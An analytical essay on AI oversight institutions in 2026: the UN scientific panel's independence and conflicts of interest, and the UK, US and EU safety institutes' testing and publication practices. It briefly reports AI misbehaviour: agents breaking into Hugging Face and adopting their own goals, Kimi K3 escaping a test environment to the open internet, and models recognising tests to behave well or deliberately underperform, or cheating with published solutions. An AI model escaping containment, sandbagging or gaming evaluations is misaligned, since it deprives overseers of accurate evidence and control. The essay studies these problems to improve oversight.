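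Most members are academics, and no country has more than two. The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that develops its own AI models. These five make up 12.5 per cent of the panel, compared with 46 per cent for business representatives on the European Union's expert group. A few other members have founded companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia.

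The UN panel started without rules on conflicts of interest, review or approval. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all the governments decides such rules.

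The panel's forty members first met on 3 March 2026 and launched a report on 1 July. According to the United Nations report, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. That is impressively fast for people who had mostly never worked together. But an outside reviewer could have caught the executive summary's slips on jobs and laboratories by comparing it with the chapters.

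The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked faster still in September, when it issued its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version" published as world leaders gathered in New York. Oweke had noted in June that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

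The members separated what the incident showed from what might happen later, and they did not predict a severe loss of control. Their immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and their "more insidious and grave" lesson was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The first requires better security and the second requires different training, so ministers need to know how confident the members are in each lesson. The press release also states that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to attach to a draft.

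The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed combining speed with checking by having working groups publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them, and final versions later. This helps if people who quote a draft go back to read the final version, which journalists seldom do.

### Who pays, who drafts and who declares an interest

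A week after the launch, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown that it was independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the founder of eBay. The report also omits members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence of capture.

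Members of the UN panel must disclose their interests to the UN, according to its FAQ, but that doesn't let outsiders check them. Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and at the IPCC a standing committee reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the medicines agency's approach and to add a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.

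On paper, governments cannot filter the panel's findings as they can the IPCC's. The UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel claims full discretion over its text. The secretariat is a better reason for concern. Its coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, runs the UN's digital office, which has its own policy goals. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted that office to provide the secretariat and had preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

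The panel has partly shielded its work from influence by the UN bodies that help produce it. Three people who helped with editing and drafting report to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration. But nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO, and the report describes no similar arrangement for them. The rapporteurs don't seem to have pushed their employers' work very hard, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel failed to build on existing instruments such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

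They also criticize the panel for warning about developers testing their own systems while relying on evidence from developers or people close to them. Their example is an estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. This is a weak example because the estimate comes from METR, an independent evaluator. But METR needs companies' cooperation for some of its work, and the panel did not explain how it allowed for such dependence.

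Tucker and colleagues make a stronger argument about disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, yet its members offered a "broad consensus" without saying how many of them had to agree, or who dissented and on which points. One advantage of this loose standard is that no single member appears to have a veto, so a threat to walk out would have less effect than it did in the EU's expert group. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether a sentence had the support of 39 members or 25.

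The critics disclosed in their article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. These ties don't weaken the argument, but readers can take them into account.

The donors came up again on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "conflicts" in that headline is ambiguous. Officials who acknowledge a conflict may be admitting that somebody's interests affected the work, or only that members declared interests and the UN dealt with them, which is how a disclosure system is supposed to work.

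The kind of tie also matters. A donor who owns shares in a developer gains if governments regulate it lightly, while someone who gave money to OpenAI when it was a small charity may own nothing and may want stricter rules. A reader would need to know which member has which tie, what the donor stands to gain, and which passages the member worked on. The UN could provide most of this by publishing the declarations and any recusals.

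### One expert in several roles

Bengio chaired both editions of the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also founded Mila, which provides part of the report's secretariat, and is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and all of these roles are public. Kahl (2026) argues in *One Expert, Many Seats* that each institution can properly check its own appointment while none checks how the appointments interact. He presents this as a question for the institutions, not an allegation against Bengio.

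Kahl also credits the UN with assessing candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreeing on measures such as recusal where necessary. If so, the panel has managed conflicts of interest better than its published report suggests, and its main failing is that it hasn't disclosed how.

Governments have good reasons to keep choosing the same few people. Someone who has chaired one assessment knows how to run another and can keep the two bodies from duplicating each other's work. But when the bodies share people, agreement between them carries less weight. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report for the "evidence dilemma" and several other points.

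Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and two international panels would each endorse 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. One endorsement raises the chance to about 73 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.55). A second, independent endorsement raises it to about 88 per cent (0.64 ÷ 0.73). If the second panel relied only on the first, the chance stays at about 73 per cent, although a minister would see two international reports that agree.

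Kahl suggests that each institution consider an expert's other roles when those roles affect the job it is offering. He does not want a global supervisor of expert appointments. A panel could also mark the findings that rely on another assessment and ask someone who worked on neither assessment to check them.

### Three designs compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
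|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments and observers nominate authors; an elected bureau chooses | The chair chooses the writers; countries and organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | The chair and the writers | The members |
| Conflict rules | Confidential disclosure and a standing committee | The report prints contributors' affiliations | Disclosure to the UN; no declarations in the first report |
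| Review comments | Published, with replies | Reviewers named, comments unpublished | Wider consultation left until after the first report |
| Dissent | Governments can have objections recorded | The text describes a range of views | "Broad consensus" with no named dissents |
| Update cycle | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates in between | A year, with thematic briefs in between |

The IPCC's main weakness is that governments edit its summary and keep true findings out of it. Readers can detect these omissions by comparing the summary with the chapters, which governments don't edit. If governments used the same design for an AI panel, delay would become a greater danger than omissions.

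The International AI Safety Report is most exposed to correlated error, because one person, the chair, chooses the writers and has final say over the text. Yoshua Bengio, the current chair, seems to have used that power to include people who disagree with him, but the next chair would not be required to do the same. Publishing the review comments would at least show which objections the writers rejected.

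The UN panel is most at risk of hiding disagreement among its members. Its forty members, who come from very different fields, agreed on a text in about four months, with no published rule for settling disputes and no wide outside review. They can adopt such a rule before their first full report in 2027 without any government's permission.

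## Government safety institutes

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report summarise other people's research. Safety institutes run their own tests, sometimes on unreleased models, so they can give ministers evidence that no commission could collect. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023. The European Commission's AI Office can test models and also enforces the EU's AI Act.

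### From a test to a minister's decision

An institute has to get access to a model, choose tests, interpret the results and decide what to publish. Ministers then decide how to respond. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A week after the model's release, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the American institute.

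The testers acknowledged that their access was limited. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their cybersecurity tests, and they estimated the model's overall skill from a single set of 41 tasks, all of which involved attacking the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

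These tasks measure how well a model carries out attacks when told to, but not what it does without being told. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce secretary that Kimi K3 had escaped another organisation's test environment in August and reached the open internet. The July results may have been accurate, but they would have misled a minister who treated them as a general assessment of the model's safety.

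Officials can also misinterpret test results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, but noted that their simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. Officials could cite the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models to reassure the public, or the completed attack to argue for restricting Chinese AI.

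Ministers may also act with little regard for test results. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The American institute seems to have run its own tests a few days earlier. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these had little influence, and attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Ministers are entitled to weigh diplomacy and trade as well as test results, but they should say when they do, so that the public doesn't mistake a political decision for a technical one.

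### What the developers control

Neither the British nor the American institute can require developers to provide access to a model. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

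The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find a danger. The scheme also gives an institute a reason to be tactful, because a developer that dislikes one report can share less before the next. This is a risk, not evidence that either institute has softened a finding.

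Developers usually see an institute's findings before the public does. They can correct factual mistakes and fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them, but they can also argue about the wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American institute's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for any public account of the testing. The June order makes access subject to nondisclosure terms.

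Many findings reach the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Transformer points out that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. That may be right, but developers write the cards, so the count also depends on what they chose to include.

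Staff move between developers and institutes, and institutes couldn't understand the models otherwise. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, heads AI safety at the American institute. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, ran the institute for four days in April 2026 before the White House removed him, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. An institute can reduce the influence of past employers by keeping new staff from testing their last employer's models for a year or two, although a small institute may have nobody else who can do the test. Such a rule should apply to staff from every developer, since removing one person because the government is quarrelling with his former employer doesn't address conflicts of interest in general.

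### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The best-studied case of a safety agency relying too heavily on a company is that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. By 2019 about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights a control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one faulty sensor.

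Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no sign that they told the agency. Late in the design, Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful, allowing it to move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

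A group of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for checking it. But in January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as part of a system with an excellent safety record. When Congress changed the law that December, it kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who represents it at a manufacturer. It also told the agency to examine a company's main safety assumptions before delegating the most critical assessments.

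An AI safety institute can fail in some of the same ways. It is much smaller than the companies it examines, which know about tests it has never seen and may change a model after the institute has tested it. An institute that tests an early version should therefore find out what changed before release and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

The comparison with the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX also fails in other ways. Government staff run the institutes' tests themselves, so they have not delegated their judgment as the FAA did. Aviation engineers also had decades of crash records and an agreed standard that a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. No comparable records or standard exist for AI. The FAA could have refused to let the 737 MAX fly, whereas the British and American institutes cannot keep a model off the market whatever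 they find.

### Three names in three years

The American institute also depends on the administration in power. The Commerce Department created it as the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Trump later ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, 2026, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*), and in autumn 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

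The mission changed more than the name suggests. The centre promises on its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, to be industry's main point of contact in government, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Each aim is legitimate, but an office that argues against foreign rules for American models has a reason not to publish evidence that foreign regulators could use. The focus on demonstrable risks could also become circular if the centre looks for a danger only after someone else has demonstrated it. In practice, the testing seems to have carried on much as before, according to Transformer's sources.

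Chris Fall succeeded Burns as the centre's director and resigned in July 2026 after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

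In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites the news site The Information for this. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to AI decision-makers.

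The Associated Press reported on 8 November that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), relies on two former officials who would not give their names. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a new group to coordinate policy and commissioned a report on the risks.

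Neither news story identifies a finding that anyone changed. The centre was also never independent of the president, because the Commerce secretary, a member of his cabinet, controls it. The informality is more worrying. If the White House formally reviewed drafts, there would be a record of what it asked for, like the marked-up letter in Australia, but a suggestion made over the phone leaves no draft to compare.

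### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Wall Street Journal* story. NIST's list of publications includes later assessments of three models, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives people. By November the Associated Press was saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too sweeping.

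All three models were Chinese, and the list includes no comparable report on an American model from the same months. Khanna complains that the latest assessments of Chinese models no longer cover censorship and propaganda, which the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study. According to the Miami Herald, the centre said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has published only a small share of them. Readers who see mainly the weaknesses of foreign models will get a distorted picture of where the danger lies.

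There is a serious case for secrecy. A detailed report could show criminals which model to use for which attack, or help a rival government copy it. Developers might also refuse to share unreleased models with an institute that published everything. The June order therefore calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be covered by the voluntary scheme.

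Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this case in a June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the centre's research helps other testers, and that its report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. In August, five Senate Democrats complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

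An institute can more easily justify keeping its methods secret than its conclusions. The Kimi K3 report gave the number of steps the model completed without giving attackers a usable set of instructions. An institute could do the same for a classified test by publishing its verdict, its confidence and the kinds of danger it looked for. Without that information, a minister who restricts a model on secret evidence is asking for the same public trust that the British government asked for over Iraq's weapons, when the warnings stayed in the classified papers.

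### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, so its legal position is about as weak as the American centre's. It is part of the science and technology ministry, and ministers could close it or change its remit without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

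The British institute has much more money and better connections than its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts the American centre's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which also counts a loan to the centre, says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This helps its findings reach the top of government quickly, but an adviser who helps make policy may find it harder to publish results that embarrass the government.

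UK AISI publishes results under its own name and has said that it does not certify models as safe. In July 2026 it released cybersecurity results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released the weights, so outsiders can check whether those results appear.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers:

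| | American centre | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand documents and test models |
| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Answers to | Commerce secretary, and reportedly the White House | Science and technology secretary | European Commission |

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that a model should fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. The Commission can then ask the developer for information, test the model through its interface or source code, and order the developer to reduce the risk. Developers that break the rules can face fines of up to 3 per cent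 of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Alerts let outside experts raise a danger that officials have overlooked or would prefer not to discuss. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and the panel needs the Commission's help to get information from a developer. The Commission also wants Europe's AI industry to grow, so it has some of the same mixed motives as the US Commerce Department. The Commission could reduce the suspicion this causes by publishing each alert, with sensitive details removed, and explaining how it responded.

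### What a pass means

When a model passes a safety test, the testers have not found a danger, and how reassuring that is depends on how hard they looked. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts would all fail about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the testers might then have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

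Its record of no full takeovers in 41 browser tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴¹ ≈ 0.66). An attacker who ran it 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but attackers can often make many more attempts than an institute can. They can also wait for better tools, or retrain a model whose weights they have downloaded.

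Tests can also exaggerate danger. A real network may have staff who notice an intruder. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding a published solution online, which makes them look more skilled than they are.

The hardest problem is that models often recognise when they are being tested. A model might then behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in use, and a test catches 70 per cent of such models with no false alarms. A pass lowers the chance to about 7 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.86). If half of the models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, it catches only 35 per cent, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 14 per cent (0.13 ÷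 0.93). Nobody knows what share of real models do this, so an institute cannot simply correct for it. It can make tests more like ordinary use, look for signs that models recognise them, and tell ministers how far to rely on a pass.

### Designing a better institute

Congress has considered establishing the American centre in statute. A House committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, according to the House Science Committee. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call (2026)). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. A statute makes an institute harder to abolish, and stable jobs may attract better staff. It does less to protect the findings if the Commerce secretary appoints the director, as the Great American AI Act would allow,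 according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

A fixed term and a rule against dismissal without published reasons could protect a director, as they would a committee's advisers. In the United States, courts may strike down such protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. Congress could at least require the president to publish the reasons for a dismissal.

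With a legal right of access, an institute would not need to keep developers happy. Legislators could limit the right to the most capable models and set a deadline for each test, so that an institute could not delay a release indefinitely. The right would also put more sensitive material in government hands, and the Congressional Research Service notes that attackers may target it. An institute should therefore test models on the developer's computers where it can, provided the developer cannot interfere.

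Giving testers access achieves little if nobody has to respond to what they find. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators of AI can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would be a good measure of an institute's influence. A government could publish this number each year even if it kept individual cases secret. A low count could mean that developers ignored the testers or had already fixed the problems.

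The duty to publish should have narrow exceptions for attack methods, personal data and genuine trade secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting governments classify the content of a record but never its existence. Under this rule, an institute would publish a list of every model it had tested, with the date of each test and the reason for withholding anything. Someone other than the minister should review those reasons, such as a judge or a committee of legislators with security clearance.

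Whoever funds an institute can also put pressure on it. Transformer puts the American centre's budget for 2026 at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. A budget fixed for several years would be harder for ministers to cut after an unwelcome report. Charging developers a fee would save taxpayers money, but the law should set the amount so that no company can negotiate it down.

Two institutes can check each other's work, but only if they work separately. Suppose each misses a danger 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. If half of each institute's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss it about 18 per cent of the time, and if they run the same test together, close to 30 per cent. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 pooled staff and equipment, which is useful for a small institute, but it did not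 give ministers two independent opinions. A second team could choose its own tests and write down its findings before seeing the first team's.

The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would also use private auditors. A federal body would accredit them, pay them from industry fees and assign them to developers. The Great American AI Act would instead require large developers to retain a licensed auditor themselves, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If two of ten accredited auditors were lenient, developers choosing their own could all pick those two, whereas random assignment would give the two only a fifth of the work.

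The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A company that expected a bad result could stay out, and a clearinghouse short of money might lower its standards to bring the company back. Government oversight would also expose the clearinghouse to the political pressure that its designers want to avoid. Congress could fix the first problem by making the fees and audits compulsory for the largest developers. The second is harder to solve, but spreading the work among several auditors would at least make it harder for an official to suppress a finding, since more than one organisation would have to agree.
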